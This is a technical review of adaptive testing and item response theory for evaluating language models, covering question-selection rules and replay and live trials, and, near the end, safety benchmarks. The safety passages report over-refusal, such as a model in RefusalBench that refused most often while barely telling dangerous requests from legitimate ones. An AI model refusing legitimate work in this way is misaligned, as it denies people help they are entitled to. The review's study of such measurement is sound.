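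*Are We Testing Too Much?* points out that adaptive tests are also harder to reproduce and compare, because each model gets its own sequence of questions from the bank. A different answer to an early question can change every question after it. Comparing two models' ability estimates requires sound calibration, which isn't needed to compare their scores on the same fixed set of questions.

A fixed subset of questions chosen for their information avoids waiting for each answer before choosing the next question, and it gives every model the same questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* describes two ways to build one from the results of a training group of models. The simpler way adds up each question's information over all the models in the group and keeps the questions with the highest totals. This can favour questions suited to the most common abilities, even after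 the subset measures those models precisely. The other way repeatedly adds the question that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. It also selects questions suited to less common abilities, because an informative question reduces a model's standard error most when the subset measures that model poorly.

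## Other ways to rank questions

The maximum-information rule relies on an ability estimate that can easily be wrong by a logit or more after three or four answers, and a highly discriminating question may then give little information. Suppose the estimate is 2 but the AI model's true ability is 0, and the bank has two questions of difficulty 2, with discriminations of 3 and 1. The rule picks the first question because it gives 2.25 units of information at the estimate, while the second gives 0.25. At the true ability, the first gives only 0.02 units, about a fifth of the 0.10 that the second gives.

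In *A Global Information Approach to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Chang and Ying (1996) object that Fisher information is local. It measures how well a question separates one ability from others very close to it, but early in a test, the tester needs to separate abilities that are far apart.

### Allowing for a wrong estimate

One remedy is to average the information over all the abilities the model might have, weighted by the posterior density p(θ):

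average information = ∫ I(θ) p(θ) dθ

Veerkamp and Berger (1994), in *Some New Item Selection Criteria for Adaptive Testing*, describe a general rule that ranks questions by a weighted average of their Fisher information across ability levels, with any weights the tester chooses. Putting all the weight on the current ability estimate gives the maximum-information rule. They also tried equal weights within a confidence interval for ability, and weights proportional to the likelihood.

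Averaging information over a range of abilities reduces the advantage of questions with high discrimination. The area under a two-parameter question's information curve equals its discrimination, so when the posterior is wide, doubling the discrimination roughly doubles the average information instead of quadrupling it. Without a prior, likelihood weighting gives every ability the same weight before the first answer, so a test with two-parameter questions would open with the most discriminating question in the bank, regardless of its difficulty.

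Chang and Ying's own remedy uses Kullback–Leibler information, which compares two abilities directly. If P̂ is the chance of success at the current estimate and P is the chance at some other ability θ, then

K(θ) = P̂ log(P̂/P) + (1 − P̂) log((1 − P̂)/(1 − P))

K(θ) is how much an answer would favour the estimate over θ on average, measured in log-likelihood, if the estimate were right. The tester adds up K(θ) over the interval within δ of the estimate and asks the question with the largest total. Zhuang and colleagues give δ = 3/√t, where t is the number of answers so far, so the interval narrows as the test goes on.

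A more direct method looks one answer ahead. For each question, the tester works out what the posterior variance would be after a right answer and after a wrong one:

expected variance = m × Var(θ | right) + (1 − m) × Var(θ | wrong)

Here m is the chance of a right answer, averaged over the current posterior. The best question is the one with the smallest expected variance. R. J. Owen proposed a Bayesian procedure of this kind in 1975, using a normal curve in place of the true posterior to keep the computation manageable. Van der Linden (1996), in *Bayesian item selection criteria for adaptive testing*, points out that computers have made this approximation unnecessary. In a study with 300 questions, van der Linden preferred, for short tests, a hybrid that predicts the posterior after each possible answer and averages the information over it.

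### Two questions that the criteria rank differently

Suppose a test starts with a standard normal prior and an ability estimate of 0. The bank has two questions of difficulty 0. One has four options, a discrimination of 2 and a guessing floor of 25%. The other is open-ended, with a discrimination of 1.5 and no floor.

| Criterion | Four-option question | Open-ended question | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
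| Fisher information at 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 | Four-option |
| Information averaged over the prior | 0.34 | 0.40 | Open-ended |
| Kullback–Leibler total from −3 to 3 | 2.66 | 3.67 | Open-ended |
| Expected posterior variance (lower is better) | 0.78 | 0.72 | Open-ended |

The four-option question is more informative than the open-ended one only at abilities between about −0.1 and 0.8. At an ability of −1, it gives 0.11 units of information and the open-ended question gives 0.34, because most of a weak model's right answers to the four-option question are guesses. The Fisher rule doesn't account for this because it compares the questions only at an ability of 0.

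The Kullback–Leibler and Fisher rules come to agree as answers accumulate. If the estimate stayed at 0, the Kullback–Leibler rule would still rank the open-ended question above the four-option one after nine answers, but by the sixteenth answer the order would reverse. When θ is close to the estimate, K(θ) is approximately half the Fisher information times the squared distance between them, so both rules produce the same ranking over a short interval. The other two criteria also approach the Fisher rule as the posterior narrows around the estimate.

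Under the Rasch model, the choice of criterion matters much less. If the posterior is symmetric about the ability estimate, the question whose difficulty matches that estimate ranks first under all four criteria.

Simulations suggest that the gains are real but short-lived. Chang and Ying simulated 40-question tests at four abilities, using 254 questions from a US national reading assessment. At an ability of −2, the Kullback–Leibler rule had a clearly lower average squared error than the Fisher rule. At the other three, it helped mainly early on, and the two rules performed equally well after about 30 questions. Veerkamp and Berger simulated banks of 200 and 400 questions with guessing floors and recommend likelihood weighting. They also found that keeping the Fisher rule but replacing the maximum-likelihood estimate with the posterior mean was a good alternative. A tester who already uses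 a prior may therefore gain little from a more elaborate criterion.

### Several abilities at once

A benchmark may depend on more than one ability, say algebra and geometry. Each question then has a discrimination for each ability, a₁ and a₂, and the log-odds of success are a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b. Its information becomes a matrix:

P(1 − P) × [a₁², a₁a₂; a₁a₂, a₂²]

The semicolon separates the two rows. The diagonal entries measure how much the answer reveals about each ability if the other is known. The off-diagonal entries reflect the fact that we can't tell which ability produced a right answer when a question needs both. Matrices from different questions add entry by entry, as single information values do.

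Ranking questions now requires reducing a matrix to one number. The D-optimal rule picks the question that most increases the determinant of the accumulated matrix. With two abilities, a larger determinant means a smaller confidence region around the pair of estimates.

Suppose a model has already answered enough questions to provide 8 units of information about algebra and 2 about geometry, and the off-diagonal entries of the information matrix are zero. The determinant is then 8 × 2 = 16. The tester can next ask an algebra question with a discrimination of 1.5 or a geometry question with a discrimination of 1, and the model has an even chance of answering either one correctly. The algebra question would add 0.56 units and raise the determinant to 17.1, while the geometry question would add 0.25 units and raise it to 18.0, so the D-optimal rule picks geometry.

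Multiplying out the determinant shows that the rule ranks questions by P(1 − P) times the error variance of the question's log-odds, given the answers so far. A question ranks high if the model is about equally likely to get it right or wrong and if it draws on a mixture of abilities that the test has measured poorly. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* reports that this rule gave more accurate scores than the Rasch version in a trial on a working agent. Zhuang and colleagues list other ways to reduce the matrix to one number, such as A-optimality, which minimises the sum of the abilities' error variances.

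The D-optimal rule does not depend on how important geometry is. If nearly all the tasks that matter require algebra, the tester may be better off with the algebra question.

### Locating ability and predicting a score

Which questions are most informative depends on whether the tester wants to estimate a model's ability, predict its score on the full benchmark, or predict how it will do on tasks it has not been given. Fisher information was designed for estimating ability.

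For the second, the tester can use score reconstruction, which fills in the unasked questions with predicted probabilities:

predicted score = (right answers + sum of P over unasked questions) / N

where N is the number of questions in the benchmark. Under the Rasch model, one logit of ability changes the expected score by the average of P(1 − P), which is also the benchmark's average information per question. An error in ability therefore matters less when the benchmark carries little information. If the average is 0.15, a standard error of 0.3 logits becomes about 4.5 percentage points of score. On a benchmark where the model scores 99%, the same error in ability becomes at most 0.3 points.

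Informative questions can still help to predict a score. Take a large Rasch bank with difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3, and a model of ability 0 that answers 45 questions. The pass rate on 45 random questions would typically miss the full score by 7.5 points. Reconstruction from the same random answers would reduce this to about 5.8 points, and reconstruction from 45 perfectly matched questions to 4.5. (Chance in the unasked answers adds a little more error, about 1.2 points if the bank has 1,000 questions.)

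All this assumes that one ability explains the whole benchmark. Suppose a tenth of the questions test a different skill and distinguish poorly between models on the main scale, so the maximum-information rule never picks them. If the AI model being tested does 30 points worse on them than the Rasch model predicts, its reconstructed score will be 3 points too high, and asking more questions about the main ability won't correct the error. A representative sample would include some of the skipped questions, even though they reveal little about θ.

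A common compromise uses both kinds of evidence. The tester sorts the benchmark into groups of similar questions, asks one from each, and weights each answer by the size of its group. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* describes how to blend this weighted score with the reconstructed one. The weighted score's share of the blend is

λ = B² / (σ²/(4n) + B²)

where B is the reconstruction's typical error in past trials, σ² is the variance of single answers and n is the number of questions asked. (The 4 reflects an assumption that well-chosen groups halve the sampling error.) With 50 questions and σ² = 0.21, the weighted score gets 28% of the weight if reconstruction is typically off by 2 points, and 70% if it is off by 5.

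Predicting a model's full score doesn't require an ability estimate. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, treat each question as a possible predictor of that score. The best questions are those whose answers together predict it most accurately, wherever they lie on the ability scale.

### Predicting tasks the model has not been given

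Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, argue that people run a benchmark mainly to learn how a model will do elsewhere. They collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, then repeatedly split the models at random into 55 for calibration and 10 for testing. In their main setting, a test model answered selected questions from 16 tasks, and the researchers predicted its scores on 112 other tasks. The calibration models had answered questions from all these tasks, so those 112 were new only to the test model.

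Their statistical model has three abilities, one of which affects every question. In preliminary experiments, they found that V-optimality worked best for choosing questions. This rule picks the question that most reduces the total error variance of the predicted log-odds on the target questions. In the algebra and geometry example, suppose the targets are 90 algebra questions and 10 geometry questions, all with a discrimination of 1. The total variance is 90/8 + 10/2, or 16.25. The algebra question would lower it to 15.51 and the geometry question to 15.69, so V-optimality picks algebra, whereas the D-optimal rule picked geometry. One weakness of V-optimality is that the total is in log-odds, so a target question the AI model will almost certainly pass counts as much as one it has an even chance of passing.

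With adaptive V-optimal selection, the average error on the 112 tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128. Part of that error is unavoidable because each task's score came from only 128 held-out questions. If a model's true success rate were 70%, even a forecast of exactly 70% would differ from the measured score by about 3 points on average.

Which selection rule works best depends on the number of questions. When Krumdick and colleagues chose the whole set in advance, the Fisher rule with a single ability did about as well as V-optimality up to 32 questions, and V-optimality did better beyond that. At 1,024 questions, a regression fitted separately to each target task overtook V-optimality. Adapting the questions to each model improved both rules at all but the largest number of questions, and widened V-optimality's lead. They also tried anchor points,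 a method that groups questions by their answer patterns or estimated parameters and asks one from the middle of each group. From about 64 questions, this did roughly as well as choosing at random.

On a single benchmark, the extra abilities made almost no difference. The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, when predicting a model's score on held-out questions from the same task. Each method used the selection rule that suited it best.

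| Method | 2 questions | 16 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability, equal discriminations | 11.8 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| One ability, Fisher rule | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Three abilities, V-optimality | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Regression | 10.2 | 6.3 | 3.7 |

These errors aren't directly comparable with those from score reconstruction. A reconstructed score includes the answers already recorded, so its error falls to zero once the model has answered the whole benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues measured error only on questions that the model could never be asked during the test.

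Estimating several abilities instead of one helps most with models whose strengths are uneven. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model, was the hardest to predict, and after 16 questions V-optimality had a much smaller error on it than the Fisher rule. The researchers left reasoning models out of the main study. In a small check on 16 tasks with one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, turning on reasoning didn't make the predictions significantly worse.

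Questions also differ in cost. With GPT-4o, an average question from one table-reasoning task cost 60 times as much as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each question's selection score by the average number of tokens that the calibration models had used on it. Doing so reduced the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Simply asking the cheapest questions worked much worse, because many of them revealed too little about the models' abilities.

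## Trials on general benchmarks

Researchers have tried adaptive testing in simulations, replay studies and live trials. In a simulation, a computer generates answers from the statistical model, so the researchers know every test taker's true ability but can't learn whether real language models behave as assumed. In a replay study, real models have already answered the whole benchmark, and the researchers reveal only their answers to the questions that the selection rule picks. Nobody knows the true abilities of real models, so the researchers compare each adaptive estimate with an estimate from all the answers. In a live trial, the language model answers each question when the rule selects it, so the researchers can also measure how much time and money the test takes.

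### Question banks calibrated on students

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal for adaptive testing of language models in *Efficiently Measuring the Cognitive Ability of LLMs*. They ran a live trial with six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on three question banks from online learning platforms, covering computer science, school mathematics and programming. They fitted the three-parameter model to students' answers and chose questions by Fisher information. GPT-4 did best and reached the level of a middling student. ChatGPT beat strong college students on two programming topics but did worse than strong students in mathematics.

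Calibrating on students puts people and language models on one scale, but the data included few answers per student. The mathematics bank had 2,242 questions and 107,674 students but only 176,155 answers, or 1.6 per student, so at least a third of the students must have answered just one question. Zhuang and colleagues estimated abilities and question parameters together by maximum likelihood. This method gives a student with a single answer an infinitely high or low ability. An infinite ability fits that answer equally well whatever the question's difficulty and discrimination, so the answer doesn't help estimate either parameter.

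Some of the resulting parameters look doubtful. One geometry question has a discrimination of −2.75, which would mean that stronger students are less likely to solve it. Zhuang and colleagues present it as a question that separates students poorly. But the information formula squares discrimination, so without guessing this question would supply up to 1.89 units, compared with 1.11 for their example of a highly discriminating one (a = 2.10). The maximum-information rule will therefore favour questions with negative discriminations unless the tester removes them.

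### Simulated test takers on real question banks

Truong and colleagues calibrated 22 datasets on the answers of real language models, but tested adaptive selection on simulated test takers. They drew 200 abilities from the standard normal distribution and gave each test taker either an adaptive test or randomly chosen questions, up to 400 in total. In the preprint, they report that the adaptive test reached a reliability of 0.95 with 53% fewer questions on average across the datasets, and 86% fewer at best. In the published version, which covers 183 models and 78,712 questions compared with the preprint's 172 and 217,268, the savings were 50% and 82%.

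If matching difficulty to ability saves half the questions, a random question must give about 0.125 units of information on average, half the peak. That is plausible for a bank whose difficulties spread over several logits. But the simulated answers follow the Rasch model exactly, so these are the savings when the rule's assumptions hold.

In a later blog post, Truong and colleagues describe a test on a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they had left out of the calibration. They used Civil Comments, a dataset that tests whether models can detect toxic comments. They treated the ability estimate from all the questions as the true ability and tracked the error over the first 200 questions. Adaptive selection had a much lower average squared error than random selection. This test is better evidence than the simulation of how the method performs on real answers, but it covers only one model and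 one dataset. Truong and colleagues have since added adaptive testing to HELM, a widely used framework for evaluating language models.

One simulation result can't be right as stated. The preprint says that the adaptive test reached 95% reliability on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, after 31 questions, and Truong and colleagues repeat the figure in the published version. With standard normal abilities, reaching 95% reliability takes at least 76 Rasch questions. Even 31 questions perfectly matched to a model's ability would give only 7.75 units of information and a reliability of 0.89.

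For 7.75 units to give a reliability of 0.95, the ability estimates would need a variance of about 2.6, but a standard normal population would give about 1.13. A scaling factor could explain the discrepancy. If the program multiplied θ − b by 1.7, as some testers do, 31 questions could give 22.4 units and a reliability of 0.96. But the paper's formula has no such factor, so this is only a guess. A constant factor would make all the question counts too low by the same proportion and leave the percentage savings about right.

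### How large a question bank has to be

The same simulation compared AIR-Bench's full bank of 4,985 questions with a bank of 50. When tests were limited to 50 questions, only those that used the full bank reached the target. Truong and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing needs a large and diverse bank.

Part of this result is unavoidable, because once a test has used all 50 questions in a bank, their order no longer matters. A bank doesn't need thousands of questions to avoid this problem. Suppose a bank's difficulties are spread evenly from −3 to 3, and a model of ability 0 answers the 31 questions closest to its ability. Those questions give an average of 0.196 units of information each if the bank has 50 questions, 0.249 if it has 500, and 0.250 if it has 5,000. A large bank only helps if enough of its questions have the right difficulty, which is hardest to arrange for the strongest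 models.

Truong and colleagues address this by generating new questions automatically. They trained a program to predict a question's difficulty from its text, then trained a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write questions of a requested difficulty, rewarding it when the predicted difficulty was close to the request. For each request, the model writes 64 candidates, and the tester keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest. On new requests, the average gap between requested and predicted difficulty was 0.15 logits.

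A gap of 0.15 logits would reduce the information by less than 1% from its peak, so errors in the predicted difficulty matter more. As a check, Truong and colleagues generated 2,000 questions in the style of AIR-Bench and collected new answers from 35 language models. For the eight models left out of the calibration, ability estimates from the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with those from the original ones. That is encouraging, but with eight models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. The check also doesn't establish that each question had the requested difficulty, because it compares the models' abilities.

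Truong and colleagues also fitted ability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute, using 77 models whose compute was known. A tester could start a new model at the predicted ability instead of at 0, which could shorten the early part of the test. Predictions of new models' answers to new questions scored 0.82 on the measure where 0.5 is chance. This doesn't prove that the predicted abilities were accurate, because much of the success came from knowing the questions' difficulties.

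### Replaying the training of six models

Hofmann and colleagues tested their method, Fluid Benchmarking, on six language models during training. Each model had between 61 and 94 saved versions, called checkpoints. They collected the checkpoints' answers to six benchmarks and replayed them for 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark. To guide the selection of questions, they used a two-parameter model fitted to the results of 102 other language models on a public leaderboard, none of them close relatives of the six test models.

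The trials used two main measures. Rank distance is the difference between a model's rank on one benchmark and its accuracy rank on another that tests a similar ability. For example, the trials used ARC Challenge to predict ranks on MMLU, since both test knowledge and reasoning. Variation is the sum of the sizes of all changes between successive checkpoints, divided by the net change over the whole run. A steadily rising curve has a variation of about 1, and a jagged one has a much higher variation.

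The adaptive method selects questions instead of drawing them at random, and it scores a model by its estimated ability instead of its accuracy. To separate the effects of these two changes, Hofmann and colleagues added a condition with random questions and ability scoring.

| Measure | Questions | Random questions, accuracy | Random questions, ability | Adaptive questions, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
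| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance | 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Variation | 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| Variation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 50 questions, ability scoring accounts for 4.1 of the 6.4 ranks gained, and adaptive selection for 2.3. Adaptive selection has the larger effect on variation, lowering it by 9.2, compared with 3.4 for ability scoring. A tester who wants to predict results on another benchmark could therefore get most of the benefit by using ability scoring on random questions with calibrated difficulties and discriminations. Choosing the questions adaptively helps much more when the goal is a smooth training curve.

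The comparison doesn't separate the effect of adapting questions to each model from that of choosing highly discriminating questions, so a fixed set of such questions might have captured some of the gain. Metabench, which uses item response theory to build a fixed subset of each benchmark, provides some evidence. With an average of 143 questions, its rank distance was 8.7, almost the same as the adaptive method's 8.6, but its variation was 17.9, compared with 5.5. A fixed set can apparently rank models about as well, though it tracks their training much less smoothly.

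If independent errors in the answers were the only cause of variation, fifty times as many questions should reduce it about sevenfold. When questions were chosen at random and models were scored by accuracy, the average variation fell less than threefold, from 29.0 to 10.2. Some of the variation may reflect real changes in the models, which adding questions would not remove. The measure also divides by the net change, so a run with hardly any overall improvement can have a very large value and dominate the average.

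Adaptive testing was particularly useful late in training. On HellaSwag, the accuracy of the model OLMo2-7B on 500 random questions fluctuated around the same level for the last 30% of training, but its ability estimate from 500 adaptively chosen questions kept rising. Over the whole run, the rank correlation between training time and measured performance was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for ability. By the end, most of the random questions were probably too easy for the model to be informative about its ability.

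Hofmann and colleagues also let the length of the test vary, stopping once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. For OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag, this took about 20 questions at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. A fixed test of 50 questions would have been longer than necessary for some checkpoints and too short for others.

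### The "false promise" dispute

In 2024, Madaan and colleagues wrote of a "false promise of item response theory" for language models. Hofmann and colleagues report that Madaan's group had found that methods for shortening benchmarks could make results vary more between training runs that differed only in random seed. Such a method could save computing time but make it harder to tell whether a change to training had helped.

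Hofmann and colleagues partly confirmed the problem when they tested TinyBenchmarks, which uses an item response model and a fixed subset of about 100 questions per benchmark. Its variation was 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random questions scored by accuracy. They argue that using the same questions for every model causes the higher variation. With 100 adaptive questions, the variation was 6.1.

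Their results suggest that ability scoring itself wasn't the cause either. With 100 random questions, ability scores had a variation of 17.8, slightly below that of accuracy. The cause may be that TinyBenchmarks, according to Li and colleagues, estimates up to 15 abilities from the answers of only 395 models, which is likely to make the estimates unstable.

Hofmann and colleagues' reply doesn't fully answer the criticism from Madaan and colleagues, who had compared runs with different seeds. Hofmann and colleagues measured changes between successive checkpoints of the same run, and a smooth curve can still be too high or too low throughout. Settling the dispute would require training the same model several times with different seeds and checking whether the adaptive estimates differ less between runs than the accuracies do.

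### Replaying a leaderboard

Li and colleagues' method, ATLAS, uses far more calibration data. They took recorded answers to five benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each benchmark, they used about 90% of the models (3,467 to 4,680, depending on the benchmark) to calibrate the questions and the rest to test the method. Before calibrating, they dropped questions that more than 95% of the models passed and questions that correlated only weakly with the total score.

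The table shows their results for the strictest stopping rule, a standard error of 0.1. The errors in the table are average differences, in units of ability, from the estimate based on the whole bank.

| Benchmark | Questions in bank | Questions asked | Error, adaptive test | Error, 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 |
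| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 |

On every benchmark, the adaptive test used fewer than 100 questions and was at least as accurate as a test of 100 randomly chosen ones. It was clearly better than the random test on ARC, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, but on GSM8K it only matched the random test's error, using 30% fewer questions.

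The advantage was smaller for predicting the benchmark score. On GSM8K, scores predicted from the adaptive answers were off by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 points for scores predicted from 100 random questions. On the other four benchmarks, the two average errors differed by at most 0.4 points.

Ability estimates and accuracy can also rank models very differently. In an example from Li and colleagues, two models each scored about 71% on ARC, but one ranked 270th by estimated ability and the other 2,612th. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the higher-ranked model solving more of the difficult questions. Those questions must also have had higher estimated discriminations, because difficulty alone can't produce this gap. The Rasch model, in which questions differ only in difficulty, would give the two models nearly the same ability, and a guessing floor makes right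 answers to very hard questions count for less. The reliability of the ranking therefore depends on the reliability of the discrimination estimates.

### New families and newer models

Splitting models at random into calibration and test groups can make a method look better than it is, because the calibration group may include models closely related to a test model. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the ARC trial with two stricter splits. In the first, they calibrated on 3,296 models and tested only on the Mixtral family, 321 models with a different internal design. In the second, they calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested on 322 released later.

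| Split | Error in ability | Error in reconstructed score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.084 | 3.2 points |
| New family | 0.091 | 4.4 points |
| Later models | 0.126 | 4.4 points |

The calibration carried over well to the Mixtral family, but the error in estimated ability was 50% higher for later models, so reusing an old question bank can make estimates less accurate. The trial used only one cut-off date and one benchmark, and models have improved a lot since 2024. Most of these questions would be easy for a current model, so its ability estimate would depend on a few hard questions whose parameters were estimated from much weaker models.

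### Why the errors exceeded the target

If the errors follow a bell curve, a standard error of 0.1 corresponds to an average error size of about 0.08. The average errors on TruthfulQA and ARC were close to this figure or below it, while those on the other three benchmarks were nearly twice 0.08. If sampling error explained all of HellaSwag's average error of 0.157, the questions would have provided only about a quarter of the calculated information.

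Li and colleagues report the uncertainty in each average error, from which we can calculate the standard deviation of the error sizes. On TruthfulQA it is about 0.05, as expected if the errors followed a bell curve. It is about 0.20 on HellaSwag and about 0.27 on WinoGrande, where a bell curve would give 0.12 for both. A minority of models must have had very large errors on these two benchmarks, even though the stated standard error was roughly the same for all models.

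One possible cause is that the two estimates were made by different methods. The adaptive test used the posterior mean, but the whole-bank reference used weighted likelihood, a version of maximum likelihood that corrects for bias. When Li and colleagues used the posterior mean for both, the error on HellaSwag fell from 0.157 to 0.087, close to the expected value. But the error fell only slightly on WinoGrande, to 0.136, and on GSM8K, to 0.138.

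The improvement on HellaSwag is puzzling. With 100 units of information, a standard normal prior moves an estimate of 2 by only about 0.02, and it should usually matter even less with the whole bank. Results on MMLU also suggest that the estimation method normally makes little difference. For college chemistry, the strict target made the adaptive test use all 77 questions in the bank, and its estimates still differed from the reference by 0.029 on average. Both used the same answers, so only the estimation method could cause this difference. The larger effect on HellaSwag may come from the numerical calculation. Programs often compute a posterior mean on a grid of abilities, and a coarse grid could make the two estimates agree more closely than they should by rounding them to the same values.

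Overestimated discriminations could also make the stated standard error too small. A standard error of 0.1 requires 100 units of information, or about 2.4 units from each of 41 questions. For that, the typical discrimination must be at least 3.1, or about 4 with a guessing floor of 25%. The maximum-information rule tends to select questions with overestimated discriminations, and a bank of 5,600 questions contains many. If the true discriminations were half as large as estimated, the questions would give about a quarter of the calculated information, enough to explain the whole gap.

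Related questions could have a similar effect, because the calculation counts shared evidence twice. Li and colleagues checked this by measuring whether models that did unexpectedly well or badly on one question tended to do the same on another. On HellaSwag, the average correlation between pairs of questions was only 0.004. Among 41 typical questions, a correlation of that size would raise the standard error by about 8%, too little to matter much. But the questions that the rule selects may be more alike than typical ones.

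Two other causes would affect a short test more than the whole bank. Li and colleagues calibrated HellaSwag in 50 separate blocks to make the calculation manageable, then aligned the blocks' scales, which was possible because every model had answered every block. Small misalignments largely cancel out over 5,600 questions, but not necessarily over 41. The benchmark may also test more than one ability. The most discriminating questions could then measure a different mix of skills than the whole bank does, and a model with an unusual skill profile would get a misleading estimate. This would fit the finding that a minority of models had large errors.

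The results don't show how much each cause contributed. A tester who wants a trustworthy margin of error should therefore measure it on models left out of the calibration, instead of relying on the standard error at which the test stopped.

### A live medical trial

Zheng and colleagues' 2026 trial on medical questions went back to calibrating on people, in this case medical students. Unlike a replay study, it could measure the time and tokens actually used. These fell slightly less than the number of questions did, because each adaptive question averaged about 14 seconds and 800 tokens, compared with 9 seconds and 630 tokens in the full bank. Choosing the questions may have taken some of the extra time, but that wouldn't explain the extra tokens. Perhaps the selected questions were longer or led the models to write longer answers.

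Using question parameters estimated from students' answers avoids the need to collect answers from hundreds of language models first. However, it assumes that questions which are hard for students are equally hard for language models, and a model might recall rare facts easily but get a simple calculation wrong. Comparing the adaptive estimate with the full-bank estimate only partly checks this assumption, because both use the same difficulties and discriminations.

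### Getting more from each answer

All these trials score each answer as either right or wrong. Many tasks allow finer scores, such as the share of software tests that a program passes or a judge's mark for a summary. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* applies adaptive testing to such continuous scores.

The possible gain follows from the general formula for information. Suppose the score lies between 0 and 1 and its expected value rises with ability along the Rasch curve, P. If its variance is k times that of a right-or-wrong answer, or kP(1 − P), the score gives at least

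(P(1 − P))² / (kP(1 − P)) = P(1 − P) / k

units of information. No score between 0 and 1 with an average of P can vary more than a right-or-wrong answer does, so k is at most 1. If k is 0.25, a well-matched question gives at least 1 unit instead of 0.25, and the test can be a quarter as long.

Scores with less variance give more information about ability when the expected score rises just as steeply with ability. A judge who gives nearly every summary a mark between 0.6 and 0.7 produces scores with little variance, but those scores may also barely differ between strong and weak models. The formula also assumes that the score reflects only ability and random noise. If the judge prefers one model's style, a longer test will make the estimate more precise but won't remove that bias.

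The length of a model's reasoning may also provide information about its ability. Tests of people sometimes use response times in a similar way, and Li and colleagues cite a method that uses them to select questions in PISA, an international assessment of school pupils. Suppose the logarithm of the reasoning's length falls by 0.3 for each logit of ability, with a standard deviation of 0.6 around that trend. The length of the reasoning on one question would then give (0.3/0.6)², or 0.25, units of information, as much as the answer to a Rasch question whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

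But some models write at length whatever their ability. If length depends only on the question and on how wordy a model is, we can use it to estimate ability only to the extent that wordiness and ability are correlated across models. Suppose abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and this correlation is 0.5 or −0.5. Even knowing a model's wordiness exactly would reduce the variance of its plausible abilities only from 1 to 0.75. That is a gain of 0.33 units of information over the whole test, about as much as one or two well-matched questions provide. With a correlation of 0.8, the gain would be 1.8 units, or about seven questions' worth. Reasoning length could therefore help noticeably in a very short test but would add little to one with a hundred questions.

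## Trials on safety benchmarks and on a working agent

To apply item response theory to a safety benchmark, researchers score a safe response as 1 and an unsafe one as 0. A question's difficulty is then the ability at which a model responds safely half the time, so most models respond unsafely to a difficult question. The formula for information stays the same, but "ability" now means a tendency to respond safely, and a stronger tendency isn't always better.

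### What "ability" means when the outcome is safe or unsafe

If every request on a benchmark is harmful, a model that refuses everything gets the highest possible ability estimate, which can be misleading. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biological research prompts, Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model tested but barely distinguished dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but told the two kinds apart better.

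Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish capabilities, where more always helps, from propensities, where both too much and too little can cause failure. For propensities, they replace the rising success curve with a hill-shaped curve, the product of a logistic curve that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit. In their example, a question about gambling has limits of −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. Models at −4 and 2 are equally likely to fail it, so the tester can't tell from a failure whether the model is too reckless or too cautious.

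A benchmark of only harmful requests avoids this ambiguity, because stricter refusal always raises the score. But its scale measures strictness rather than judgement. Adding harmless requests creates a different problem. The research institute Ai2 found that in WildJailbreak, which contains both kinds, success on the harmful prompts was associated mainly with safety, while success on the harmless ones was associated mainly with general reasoning.

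### Scores near the ceiling

Most current models refuse plainly harmful requests. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and rarely refused harmless ones. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the published results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a suite of safety benchmarks. The average pass rate was between 92% and 94% on three of the suite's datasets, but 67% on HarmBench.

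For a model with an average pass rate, the p(1 − p) limit for Rasch questions is 0.22 units of information per question on HarmBench and 0.06 to 0.07 on the other three datasets.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* argues that ability estimates can separate models whose raw scores cluster near the maximum. Part of this separation comes only from the change of scale. Suppose two models respond safely to 98 and 99 of 100 equally difficult questions. Their scores differ by one point and their estimated abilities by 0.70 logits. The standard error of the ability difference is about 1.2 logits, so the models are no easier to tell apart than they were by raw score. A two-parameter item response model can separate models better if its discrimination estimates are accurate.

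### Six safety benchmarks

The same study replayed recorded answers to six safety benchmarks. Four sets of answers came from HELM, and the researchers collected the other two, for SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, from 29 models. Each benchmark had answers from 29 to 82 models. In each of 70 to 100 random splits, they held out 10 models and used Fluid Benchmarking, the adaptive method of Hofmann and colleagues, to choose questions for them. They then compared the resulting ranking of the 10 models with the ranking by full-benchmark score.

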